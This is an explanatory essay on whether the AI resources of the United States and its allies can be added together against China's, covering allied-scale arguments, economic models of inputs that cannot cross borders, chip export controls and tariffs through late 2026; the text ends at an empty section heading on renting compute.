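# Can allied countries' AI resources be added together? Chips, factories, talent, money and data across borders

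## What does it mean to add up allies' AI resources?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on advanced chips, the factories that make them, electricity, skilled people, money and data. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* points out that no country can supply all of these for itself. Analysts who compare the democracies with China therefore tend to add the resources of the United States to those of its treaty allies, such as Japan and Germany, and close partners, such as Taiwan and Singapore. The coalition's total is usually well above China's.

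One objection to adding up allies' AI resources is that no one can use them as a single pool. Export rules hold some chips back, immigration limits keep engineers out, data laws restrict what may cross a border, and a government that pays for a chip factory generally wants it on its own soil. If this objection is right, the totals overstate what the coalition can do.

### The case for allied scale

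The best-known version of the sum comes from *Underestimating China* (Campbell and Doshi, 2025), a Foreign Affairs essay by two former Biden administration officials. Kurt Campbell was deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi worked on China and Taiwan at the National Security Council. The essay distinguishes a country's size from its scale, which is its ability to turn size into efficiency and productivity, and so to outcompete rivals. Britain industrialised first and dominated world trade from a small base, but its share of world manufacturing fell by half between 1870 and 1910, as Germany and the United States applied similar methods to larger home markets. Some in Britain foresaw this decline and hoped to bind Canada, Australia, New Zealand and southern Africa into one larger unit with Britain, but they failed and the colonies went their own way.

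Campbell and Doshi think the United States is now roughly where Britain was. China has about twice America's manufacturing capacity. They propose "allied scale", which Doshi defined in *Balancing a Bigger China* (2026) as the ability to pool capability with partners across the economic, technological and military domains. In practice, Japanese and Korean firms would help build American ships, Taiwanese firms would build chip factories in the United States, Washington would share more of its best military technology, and the United States and its partners would impose common tariffs on Chinese goods.

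According to the 2025 essay, the coalition has a combined economy of $60 trillion, compared with China's $18 trillion. It accounts for about half of world manufacturing, compared with China's third, and spends about twice as much as China on defence.

The size of the coalition's economic lead over China depends on which prices are used. At market exchange rates, the coalition's economy is more than three times China's, but after adjusting for what money buys locally, the ratio drops to a little over two. Doshi told the podcast ChinaTalk in April 2025 that the adjusted figure better reflects strategic inputs with local prices, such as infrastructure, weapons and government staff. Neither ratio fits AI spending well, because some AI inputs have local prices and others don't. A builder in Guizhou costs far less than one in Virginia, while an imported chip costs about the same in dollars everywhere.

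The lists also differ in membership. The 2025 list names the United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, New Zealand and the European Union. Doshi's 2026 list adds Britain and Taiwan. This adds little to the allies' total economic output but a great deal to their AI resources, because the chipmaker TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI processors in Taiwan. Both lists include India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and neither includes Singapore.

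Campbell and Doshi wrote in 2025 that without coordination, the coalition's advantages would remain "largely theoretical". A year later, Doshi said in a keynote at Stanford, "That advantage is entirely theoretical," according to Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026). In a September 2025 newspaper essay, *America alone can't match China. With allies, it just might*, however, they wrote that with America's partners on board "there is no competition". They still presented allied scale as something to build, but a reader who remembers only the figures may think the coalition already has that combined strength.

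Doshi's replies to sceptics deal mainly with politics. He argues that the alternatives to allied scale are worse, that alliances have survived earlier shocks such as France's departure from NATO's unified command, and that allied economies still need American markets and weapons. He may be right on all three points without having answered the objection. Even if an American president were on excellent terms with Japan and Germany, US visa limits and export controls would remain, and Japanese and German voters would still expect subsidised factories to open at home.

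### How an index does the adding

Dollars and factory output at least come in common units. There is no natural way to add a supercomputer to a researcher, so the makers of an index first turn both into scores. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, did this at Harvard's Belfer Center for 25 countries and five technologies: AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. For AI they use eight headings, which they call pillars. Under each heading they rescale the national figures so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

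score = (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

They then multiply each score by a weight, add the results and scale the sum to 100. Funding and human capital each have a weight of 20 percent. Computing power, algorithms and data each have 15 percent, the accuracy of a country's best models has 10 percent, and regulation and international role each have 2.5 percent.

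A weighted sum lets plenty of one resource make up for a shortage of another. In a worked example in Rosenbach and colleagues' annex, an imaginary country scores 0.06 on computing power and 0.54 on international role, which covers things like taking part in AI summits and signing safety guidelines. Computing power adds 0.9 points to the country's total AI score of 6.1, while international role adds 1.35. In real AI development, shortages are harder to make up for, as Rosenbach and colleagues recognise when they discuss India and Brazil, which have strong human capital and data but too little computing power to take full advantage of them.

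They also combine France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom into a single European actor, as Campbell and Doshi do for the whole coalition. Across all five technologies, this Europe reaches roughly half the American total and two thirds of the Chinese one. In AI alone, it is about level with China, and both are far behind the United States. None of the seven countries comes near the combined position by itself.

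But according to the paper, Europe's ability to fulfil its potential will depend on "the integration of governance and capital across the region". In AI, it cites start-ups that stay small because national markets divide them, and European Union data protection rules that complicate the training of large models. Two of the seven countries, Turkey and the United Kingdom, are outside the Union. If integration is a concern even though the other five share a single market and a currency, it is a bigger concern for a coalition that stretches from Canada to South Korea.

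The AI scores also rest on rough proxies. Rosenbach and colleagues measure computing power by counting ranked supercomputers, and acknowledge that this misses both total capacity and capacity built for AI. They measure human capital by publications, although much of the important work now happens inside companies. Most of their data date from 2023. The tied AI scores of Europe and China are therefore weak evidence about how much computing power either has at the end of 2026. The index is more useful as a clear example of the method, including the warning that the total describes potential.

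### What goes into the total

An AI input is anything needed to build or run AI systems, and six of them matter most. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips installed in data centres and switched on, so a chip in a warehouse does not count. Chip factories, known as fabs, make those chips on silicon wafers with equipment that, in some cases, only one or two companies in the world can build. Skilled people design the models and keep the fabs and data centres running. Capital pays for all this, often years before any revenue arrives. Data are the text, images and records that models learn from. Electricity runs the chips and their cooling systems. A developer needs very large amounts of most of these at once to produce a frontier model, which is one of the most capable at the time.

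The allied total for an input is the sum of the amounts held by all the countries counted. This total would measure strength directly if the input were fungible, meaning that a unit held in one country could do the same work for a user in another at little extra cost. Dollars come close to being fungible, but engineers who lack a visa to work in the other country do not.

What matters in practice is the usable total: the part of the allied total that a particular user could apply to a particular purpose within a particular time. The shortfall is the discount:

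discount = 1 − (usable total ÷ allied total)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the allies hold 100 units of compute and an American company wants to train a model this year. It can get 60 units at home and rent 15 abroad. The other 25 are unavailable because of other users, local rules or long contracts, so the discount is 25 percent. The discount would change if the company had five years, or if the user were a Japanese hospital network that wanted to run an existing model, even with the same allied total. A discount can also measure lost output, which may be larger or smaller than the loss of inputs. For example, chips without electricity produce nothing.

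Much of the law behind these discounts concerns licensing. An export licence is government permission that a seller must obtain before sending a controlled item, technology or service to a foreign place or person. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls, lists universities, high-technology research institutions and the computer sector among the typical users of such licences. The rules exempt permanent residents, people with protected status, such as refugees, and basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

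Export rules differ on which country counts as a person's own. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the commercial export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the rules for military items count every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian is thus Canadian under the commercial rules and both Canadian and Iranian under the military ones. So a citizen of an allied country may still face limits on their work because of an earlier citizenship, even in California.

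### Three ways to share, and three kinds of control

An input in one country can serve a user in another without any pooling. Sometimes the input moves, as when a company ships chips to Osaka, a Korean engineer takes a job in Texas, or a Norwegian fund buys shares in a Californian start-up. Sometimes the user reaches it remotely, as when a firm in Lisbon rents chips in Virginia over the network. Sometimes only its product moves. For example, chips made in Taiwan's fabs are used in American data centres.

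Remote use is already the only option for many cloud customers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a study that found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large linked data centres. Those 132 regions are in just 33 countries, 24 of which have the equipment to train models. Developers outside those 33 countries can rent AI chips from the providers studied only across a border.

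Trade also complicates the objection. Campbell and Doshi want Taiwanese firms to build fabs on American soil, but American companies can already use Taiwan's fabs by buying the chips. Moving a fab protects the chip supply against a blockade or an earthquake, but adds much less to what a customer can order in an ordinary year. An analyst should therefore count most of Taiwan's output as usable when estimating what the allies could build in peacetime, but very little of it when estimating what they could build during a war over Taiwan.

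National tallies are also difficult because an input may be located in one country, owned in a second and subject to the command of a third country's government. Singapore's fabs, for example, account for roughly 10 percent of world semiconductor exports by value, yet Rosenbach and colleagues found no Singaporean firm under wafer fabrication in the industry map they used. Foreign companies such as America's Micron and Taiwan's United Microelectronics own many of the plants. Singapore is therefore a substantial chip producer when fabs are counted by location but a very minor one when they are counted by headquarters, and anyone who mixes the two methods may count the same fab twice.

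Data centres show the same pattern on a larger scale. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of them, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 percent. These are rough estimates. The paper uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and no operator could be identified for 36 percent of the total value, so the true American share might well be higher.

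Both the host state and the operator's home state may have a legal claim on such a site, the first because the building stands on its territory and the second because the company is its national. Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. How much to discount the allied total therefore depends on who would use the compute. The discount should be small for an American cloud company, which already controls much of the compute that a table lists under Europe or Asia. For a host government, however, someone else may control part of the compute listed as its own.

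### The objection, step by step

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows:

1. A total measures a coalition's strength only if its members can combine the parts or coordinate their use.
2. Law and policy stop the members from combining many of the parts.
3. Coordination between governments does not make up the difference.
4. So the total overstates the coalition's strength.

The sections that follow test each premise, and all of them are open to question. A total can matter even when its parts can't be combined. If French engineers train a good model in Paris on chips in France, the coalition has one more good model, whether or not anyone in Washington could have used those chips. The claim about law and policy is factual, and the facts differ for chips, engineers and money. That claim also leaves open how much value can cross borders through remote use or trade when the input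 itself cannot move.

Recent reporting gives some support to the objection about coordination. Browne (2026), in *The US needs 'allied scale' to counter China*, accepts that the allies acting together would far exceed China in manufacturing, but describes Washington's current efforts, including the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, as ad hoc projects that do not amount to a strategy. He also thinks American tariffs on Canada and other allies are working against coordination.

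Even if every premise holds, the conclusion gives only the direction of the effect. How much it matters depends on the size of the discount and the size of the coalition's lead. A coalition with one and a half times China's manufacturing share loses its advantage once the discount reaches a third. If the comparison is instead between whole economies at market exchange rates, $60 trillion for the coalition and $18 trillion for China, the discount would have to reach 70 percent. Both thresholds assume that China's own total needs no discount, and they rise if it does.

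## How much is lost when inputs cannot move?

A small model shows when the objection's first premise, about combining or coordinating inputs, is true. All the model's numbers are invented.

### Two countries and two inputs

Country A has 90 units of compute and 40 units of talent. Country B has 10 units of compute and 60 of talent. Suppose that output depends on both inputs in this way:

output = √(compute × talent)

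A single user with all the inputs would produce √(100 × 100) = 100. Working separately, A produces √(90 × 40) = 60 and B produces √(10 × 60) ≈ 24.5. Their combined output is 84.5, so the discount is about 15 percent.

The square root is only one possible rule. The table compares it with two extremes.

| Output equals | A alone | B alone | Sum | Pooled | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average of the two inputs | 65 | 35 | 100 | 100 | none |
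| the square root of their product | 60 | 24.5 | 84.5 | 100 | about 15% |
| the smaller of the two inputs | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Under the average rule, a country short of compute can make up for it with more talent, so it doesn't matter where the inputs are. Under the smaller-of-two rule, 50 units of A's compute and 50 units of B's talent go unused because each country lacks enough of the other input. Inputs that are worth little without each other are called complementary. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite under the average rule, one under the square-root rule and zero under the smaller-of-two rule.

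All three rules have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, so the whole loss comes from mismatched proportions. If A had 70 units of each input and B had 30 of each, they would produce 70 and 30 under every rule, and the allied total would be correct even though nothing had crossed the border. The objection therefore holds only if inputs cannot move and either the allies hold them in different proportions or size brings some advantage.

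### Which rule is closest to AI?

Many people who write about AI assume something near the bottom row. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input, because chips need power, powered chips need data, and all of them need people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) says computer scientists also seem to treat the main inputs to a model as complementary.

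For compute and researchers, the evidence is less clear. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company trying to keep costs down will use more compute per employee as wages rise relative to the price of compute, and that the size of this response shows how well compute replaces people. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes the two fairly good substitutes.

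They then tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. This time the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, which puts researchers and experiments in the bottom row of the table.

With equal weights on the two inputs, the discount for countries A and B would be about 6 percent at an elasticity of 2.58 and 50 percent at an elasticity of zero. The study can't show which elasticity is closer to the truth. It has only 27 observations, and for lack of better data Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate.

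### When one input can move

The best reply to the objection is that the allies may not need to move every input. Suppose talent cannot cross the border but compute can, and A sends B 50 units of compute. A now has 40 units of each input and B has 60 of each, so together they produce 40 + 60 = 100. The discount disappears under all three rules.

Moving talent instead of compute would produce the same total gain on paper. If 50 units of talent went from B to A, A would have 90 of each input and B would have 10 of each. But B would lose five sixths of its skilled people and end up with 10 percent of the combined output, compared with 60 percent if compute moved. Governments that agree on the size of the gain may therefore still disagree about which input should move.

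The allies do not have to move all 50 units to benefit. Under the square-root rule, moving the first 10 raises joint output from 84.5 to 91.2, which recovers more than two fifths of the loss. The first units are worth the most because B is so short of compute.

Transfers usually cost something. Suppose that a fifth of each unit disappears on the way, as a stand-in for delays, legal work and slower connections. If A sends x units, B receives only 0.8x:

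output = √(40 × (90 − x)) + √(60 × (10 + 0.8x))

A should keep sending compute until the next unit would reduce its own output by as much as it would raise B's, which happens at about 43 units. A then produces 43.2 and B produces 51.8, for a total of 95. Even a fairly wasteful channel therefore cuts the discount from about 15 percent to 5. Under the smaller-of-two rule, A would still send all 50 surplus units, B would receive 40, and total output would rise from 50 to 90.

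Moving chips may help little when production also depends on a third input that cannot move. Suppose country A has 90 units of chips, 40 of talent and 90 of electricity, while country B has 10, 60 and 10, and only chips can move. If output equals the smallest of the three inputs, A produces 40 and B produces 10. Shipping 50 units of chips to B adds nothing, because B has no spare electricity to run them. If the inputs can partly substitute for one another, so that output is the cube root of their product, the two countries produce a total of 86.9 before any transfer. The best transfer, about 19 units of chips from A to B, raises the total to 89.4 and recovers only about a fifth of the loss.

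Remote access avoids the problem. If B's researchers use 50 units of A's chips remotely, the chips still run on A's electricity, and joint output returns to 100 under both three-input rules. B is importing computing time, which combines chips and electricity, two inputs that would be hard to move separately. Whether a coalition can make up for an input that cannot move therefore depends partly on what it allows across the border, and a ban on remote use could reduce its output more than a ban on shipping chips.

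### Trade in place of movement

Economists have long known that countries can trade a product instead of moving the inputs used to make it. Robert Mundell wrote in 1957 that "commodity movements and factor movements are substitutes" (quoted in Springer, 2000, *Do We Have to Consider International Capital Mobility in Trade Models?*). Factors are inputs such as labour and capital. Mundell showed that, under certain conditions, free trade in goods and free movement of capital lead to the same prices and welfare.

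Countries A and B can illustrate this if there are two kinds of AI work. Suppose that training large models takes three units of compute for each unit of talent, while adapting them for particular industries takes seven units of talent for each unit of compute. A pooled coalition would put 90 units of compute and 30 of talent into training, and the remaining 10 and 70 into adaptation. The two countries can do exactly the same without moving any input:

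| | Compute in training | Talent in training | Compute in adaptation | Talent in adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5 | 29.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 59.5 |
| Total | 90 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

Country A does nearly all the training, country B does nearly all the adaptation, and they trade the results. Neither country is idle, and the discount from inputs being unable to move is zero.

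Samuelson (1949), in *International Factor-Price Equalisation Once Again*, used a parable to make this less surprising. In a world without borders, an angel tells some of the workers and land that they are now American and the rest that they are European. As long as goods trade freely, the new border does not change production. A geographer would find two countries with very different ratios of labour to land but identical wages and rents.

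Trade can fully make up for inputs that cannot move only if each country's mix of inputs lies between the mixes that the two industries use. In the example, B has six units of talent per unit of compute, just under the limit of seven. If adaptation could employ only four units of talent per unit of compute, B's 10 units of compute would occupy at most 40 of its 60 units of talent, and trade would no longer be enough.

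Samuelson added that wages and rents can no longer be presumed equal when there are three factors and only two goods. *The Theorems of International Trade with Factor Mobility* finds that the result depends on how the number of international markets, for goods and factors together, compares with the number of factors. Each additional market, including one for a factor itself, can help to make up for another factor that cannot move. The market in computing time did roughly this for countries A and B.

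Mundell's result also requires the same technology in both countries, competitive markets, constant returns and no barriers to trade, and AI doesn't satisfy these conditions well. According to Springer, later work found that trade and capital movements can reinforce each other when these conditions fail, which makes Mundell's result a rather special case. Nvidia has a very large share of the market for AI chips, so that market isn't competitive in the sense the theory requires. Some governments also restrict the goods themselves, and trade can replace the movement of engineers only if the chips, services or models they help to make can cross the border.

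### Projects too large to divide

Some projects need a minimum amount of compute under one control, so the assumption so far, that half the inputs can produce half the output, doesn't hold for them. Suppose a training run needs 80 units. A country with 90 can do it, but two uncoordinated countries with 50 each can't, although they have 100 in total. The discount for this project is 100 percent, even if each country has the right proportion of talent to compute.

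Dividing the allies' compute 90 to 10 wasted a good deal of output in the first example, but it is therefore the better split here. The country with 90 units still gains nothing from its ally's 10 for this one project.

The pair with 50 units each can still succeed if inputs can move between them. One country needs 30 more units, so if a fifth is lost on the way, the other must send 37.5 and keep 12.5. To do this, they must agree on whose project it is, which is harder than agreeing to trade because one country gives up most of its own capacity for a time.

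Allowing more time may also help. If the job needs a fixed amount of processing and can run on fewer chips, 50 units will take 1.6 times as long to finish it, so a one-year project takes a little over 19 months. Having fewer chips is then a problem only if the project has a deadline, which matters most to a country trying to stay at the frontier.

Research is easier to divide if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu build this into their second model. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. A small ally can contribute a lot to that kind of work, but much less to questions that require a full-sized run.

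### How large are real losses?

No one has directly measured what allies lose by keeping AI inputs apart. The closest well-known estimates concern factories within one country. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates how much output China and India lost because capital and workers were in the wrong plants. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour.

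Their method compares how much revenue plants in the same industry earn from a typical bundle of inputs. If one of two equally capable firms gets cheap credit from a state bank and the other has to borrow at high rates, the first will invest in projects that earn little while the second turns down projects that would earn more. Moving some capital to the second firm would raise total output. If nothing stood in the way, capital and workers would keep moving until every plant in the industry earned the same revenue from that bundle, so a wide spread is a sign of misallocation.

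Hsieh and Klenow measured the spread with plant records from India for 1987 to 1994 and from the United States for selected years between 1977 and 1997, and with company records from China for 1998 to 2005. In the latest year for each country, a plant near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) earned about five times as much per bundle as one near the bottom (the 10th) in China and India, and 3.3 times as much in the United States. They then calculated what would happen if capital and labour moved between plants in the same narrow industry until the differences vanished:

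| | Productivity gain from removing all differences | Productivity gain from reaching the US level |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86–115% | 30–50% |
| India | 100–128% | 40–60% |
| United States | 30–43% | – |

A gain of 30 to 50 percent means actual output was 23 to 33 percent below what it could have been. This shortfall corresponds to the discount in the two-country example and is somewhat larger than the 15 percent under the square-root rule.

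Hsieh and Klenow prefer the comparison with the United States because part of the spread probably comes from bad data and from features of business that their model omits. The results also depend on how readily customers switch between the products of different plants. When they raised their measure of this switching from 3 to 5, China's full gain for 2005 rose from 87 to 184 percent. Discarding more of the extreme observations instead lowered the gain from 87 to 69 percent. Rotemberg and White (2017) also raise the concern that data errors can look like misallocation. The estimates support the claim that badly placed inputs can reduce output by a large share, but the percentages are not a sound basis for estimating losses in AI.

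The calculation gives an apparent loss of a quarter or more even for plants in the United States, which share a currency, a labour market and a federal government. Klenow (2022) adds that much of the variation in what American manufacturers earn from their capital occurs within firms, so having a single owner doesn't remove it either. No real country or company is therefore likely to reach the pooled output of 100 in the two-country example. A fairer measure is how much more the coalition loses than a single large country does.

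Estimates of the loss across borders can be far higher. *Economics and Emigration* (Clemens 2011) reviews models in which removing all barriers to migration would often add 50 to 150 percent to world output. Removing the remaining barriers to trade or to capital would add at most a few percent. The gains from migration require at least half the population of poor countries to move to rich ones, so we can learn little from them about engineers in Germany or Japan. But some of the models, unlike the two-country example, allow the same person with the same equipment to produce more in one country than in another.

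That weakens the reply about one mobile input. Suppose that A produces 50 percent more than B from any combination of compute and talent, perhaps because its companies are better organised. If both inputs can move, the best arrangement puts everything in A and yields 150. If neither can move, the two countries produce 114.5. If only compute can move, they produce at most about 122.5, which is 18 percent below the fully pooled result, because B's researchers are still in the less productive country. Remote access to A's chips would help only if it also gave those researchers A's productivity advantage.

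### What the models leave out for AI

The examples treat compute and talent as separate inputs, but AI systems now do some of the work of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts AI capabilities as an input to research alongside human labour. A country with spare compute can use some of it to make up for a shortage of researchers.

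Under the square-root rule, if one unit of compute running automated researchers could do the work of one unit of talent, A would use 25 of its 90 units this way and produce 65 instead of 60. B has no spare compute and would still produce 24.5, so the discount would fall to 10.5 percent. If one unit of compute could do the work of three units of talent, A would produce 89.5 by itself. The pair would produce 114, compared with 115.5 if pooled, a discount of about 1 percent. The allied total would then be almost exactly right, but mainly because A would have little further need for B's researchers.

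How far this can go depends on how much of the work still needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do, with the human share shrinking as the technology improves. While that share is large, a shortage of people limits how much extra automated researchers can add. By design, the model excludes another limit, a shortage of compute for experiments, which would hurt a country like B most.

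The examples also cover only one period, but AI output feeds into later research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities had made AI research about 9 percent more productive, and that this effect was growing. They put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15 percent. Even below that threshold, a coalition that loses output this year may have weaker tools next year, so a small discount can grow.

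Finally, adding the two countries' outputs assumes that each contributes something different. If A and B train nearly identical models, the coalition has less than the sum of their outputs, and the true discount is larger than in these examples. The discount is smaller if A discovers a better way to train models and shares it, because B can use the method without taking anything from A.

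## Do AI chips and computing time cross allied borders?

The allies in the example of countries A and B recovered most of their loss once compute could cross the border. In practice, AI chips can be exported to most of America's treaty allies without a licence, and customers in friendly countries can rent computing time abroad almost freely. Singapore and a few other partners have faced tighter rules since November 2026. A chip that reaches an ally also needs electricity, which can take years to arrange.

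### Where the compute is

Most of the coalition's compute is already in the United States. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union had less than 5 percent. They knew of no major concentration of operating AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic.

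If the United States has 75 units of compute and the European Union has 5, as these shares imply, an American company that could use nothing in Europe would lose 5 units out of 80, or about 6 percent. A European company that could use nothing in the United States would lose about 94 percent. Limits on sharing compute across borders therefore make little difference to how much of this total an American company can use, while the amount a European company can use depends almost entirely on American law and on what American cloud companies are willing to rent out.

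The American figure is based on a database of large AI clusters from the research group Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The true shares could therefore differ by quite a few percentage points, and they will have changed since 2025, but only a very large error would mean that the dependence runs the other way.

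The American share of the allied total is probably even higher when computing power is counted by owner rather than by location. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which is at least five times as much as the total located in the European Union. Some of Google's chips are outside the United States, so the two counts overlap. American companies also account for about half of the investment in the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues studied.

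### Who may receive the chips

American export rules cover the leading AI chips even when they go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Europe, because the chips depend on American technology. The United States can therefore restrict the chip trade between two of its partners.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and relaxed it for some countries. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes three tiers of countries. Companies from 18 favoured destinations, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips to those destinations without a licence if they certified how they would use them. Officials would normally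 refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries were in a middle tier, with a limit on how much computing power they could import.

The rule measured that limit in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Each country in the middle tier could have 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as much. Orders of up to about 1,700 of these chips a year per customer did not need a licence.

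This middle tier included many countries that analysts count as part of the coalition. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were favoured destinations. Poland, a NATO ally, was not, and neither were India, Mexico and Singapore. A Polish company would have faced limits that a German competitor in the same single market would not.

The rule also limited where companies could put their own chips. A company from a favoured country could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but it could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. A company that followed these limits could not have moved its computing power freely among allied countries.

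The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older controls on China remained. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence for advanced chips even if its office or data centre is in another country.

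In March 2026, US officials considered a replacement that would have tied some foreign purchases of AI chips to investment in the United States. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that under one draft, a country that wanted 200,000 chips or more might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and even installations of fewer than 1,000 could have needed a licence. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a permit requirement that would cover virtually all exports of AI chips, including those to allies.

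Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that such broad requirements raised concerns about their use as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Individual deals still link chips to investment. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States as part of their chip agreements, and the department said in March that it was discussing how to formalise that approach.

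### The November 2026 rule

The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica.

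The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, describes allegations that Megaspeed's regional subsidiaries funnelled more than $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its local subsidiary found server racks without AI chips.

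The new licence requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, as long as the exporter files certain reports. The main cases now look like this:

| Who will use the chips | Where | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company | Singapore | No, but the exporter must report |
| A Singaporean cloud company | Singapore | Yes |
| A Japanese cloud company | Singapore | Yes |
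| A Japanese cloud company | Japan | Generally no |
| A data centre that sells large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned companies | Anywhere outside the United States | Yes |

An American company can therefore move chips from Texas to its own data centre in Singapore more easily than a Japanese company can move them from Osaka to a neighbouring site there. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls this a two-tier operating environment. The owner's nationality matters more here than how friendly the two governments are, so an analyst who counts Singapore's data centres as partner compute needs to know who owns them to judge how easily they can expand.

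Singaporean companies can still get chips if a licence is granted, and they can rent computing time from the exempt American providers. But when they rent, the provider sets the prices, the contract terms and the order in which customers are served. Singapore's government has said it is exploring how to secure trusted access for its own companies.

The rule could also change, even though it already has legal force. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule, and the commerce secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting other officials. A company planning a data centre over several years has to allow for the possibility that its host country will be added.

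### A tariff and a place in the queue

The United States also taxes some AI chips. On 14 January 2026, the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and products that contain them. It exempted imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that enter the country but are not intended for use there, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains.

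The tariff covers only chips within two narrow performance bands, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips are outside both bands. A German company that has H200s shipped directly from Taiwan pays no tariff, because the chips never enter the United States. If it buys them from an importer's American warehouse, the tariff applies and the importer cannot reclaim it when the chips leave the country.

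Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers will probably have to pass through the United States, which would make them subject to the tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect the day after the proclamation, allows case-by-case approval of H200-class exports to China, but only after a laboratory in the United States has tested a sample. For now, the tariff does little to keep chips from allies, but the proclamation leaves room for broader semiconductor tariffs later, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

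The same January rule gives American buyers priority. Exporters must certify that selling these chips to China will not delay any order from a US customer for use in the United States. They must also show that chip factories will not divert capacity from American users. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

Allied customers have no such protection. An exporter could still meet these conditions if a sale to China delayed an order from a hospital network in Osaka. The rule gives neither buyer priority, so an ally that is free to buy chips may still have to wait for them when they are scarce.

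### Renting instead of shipping

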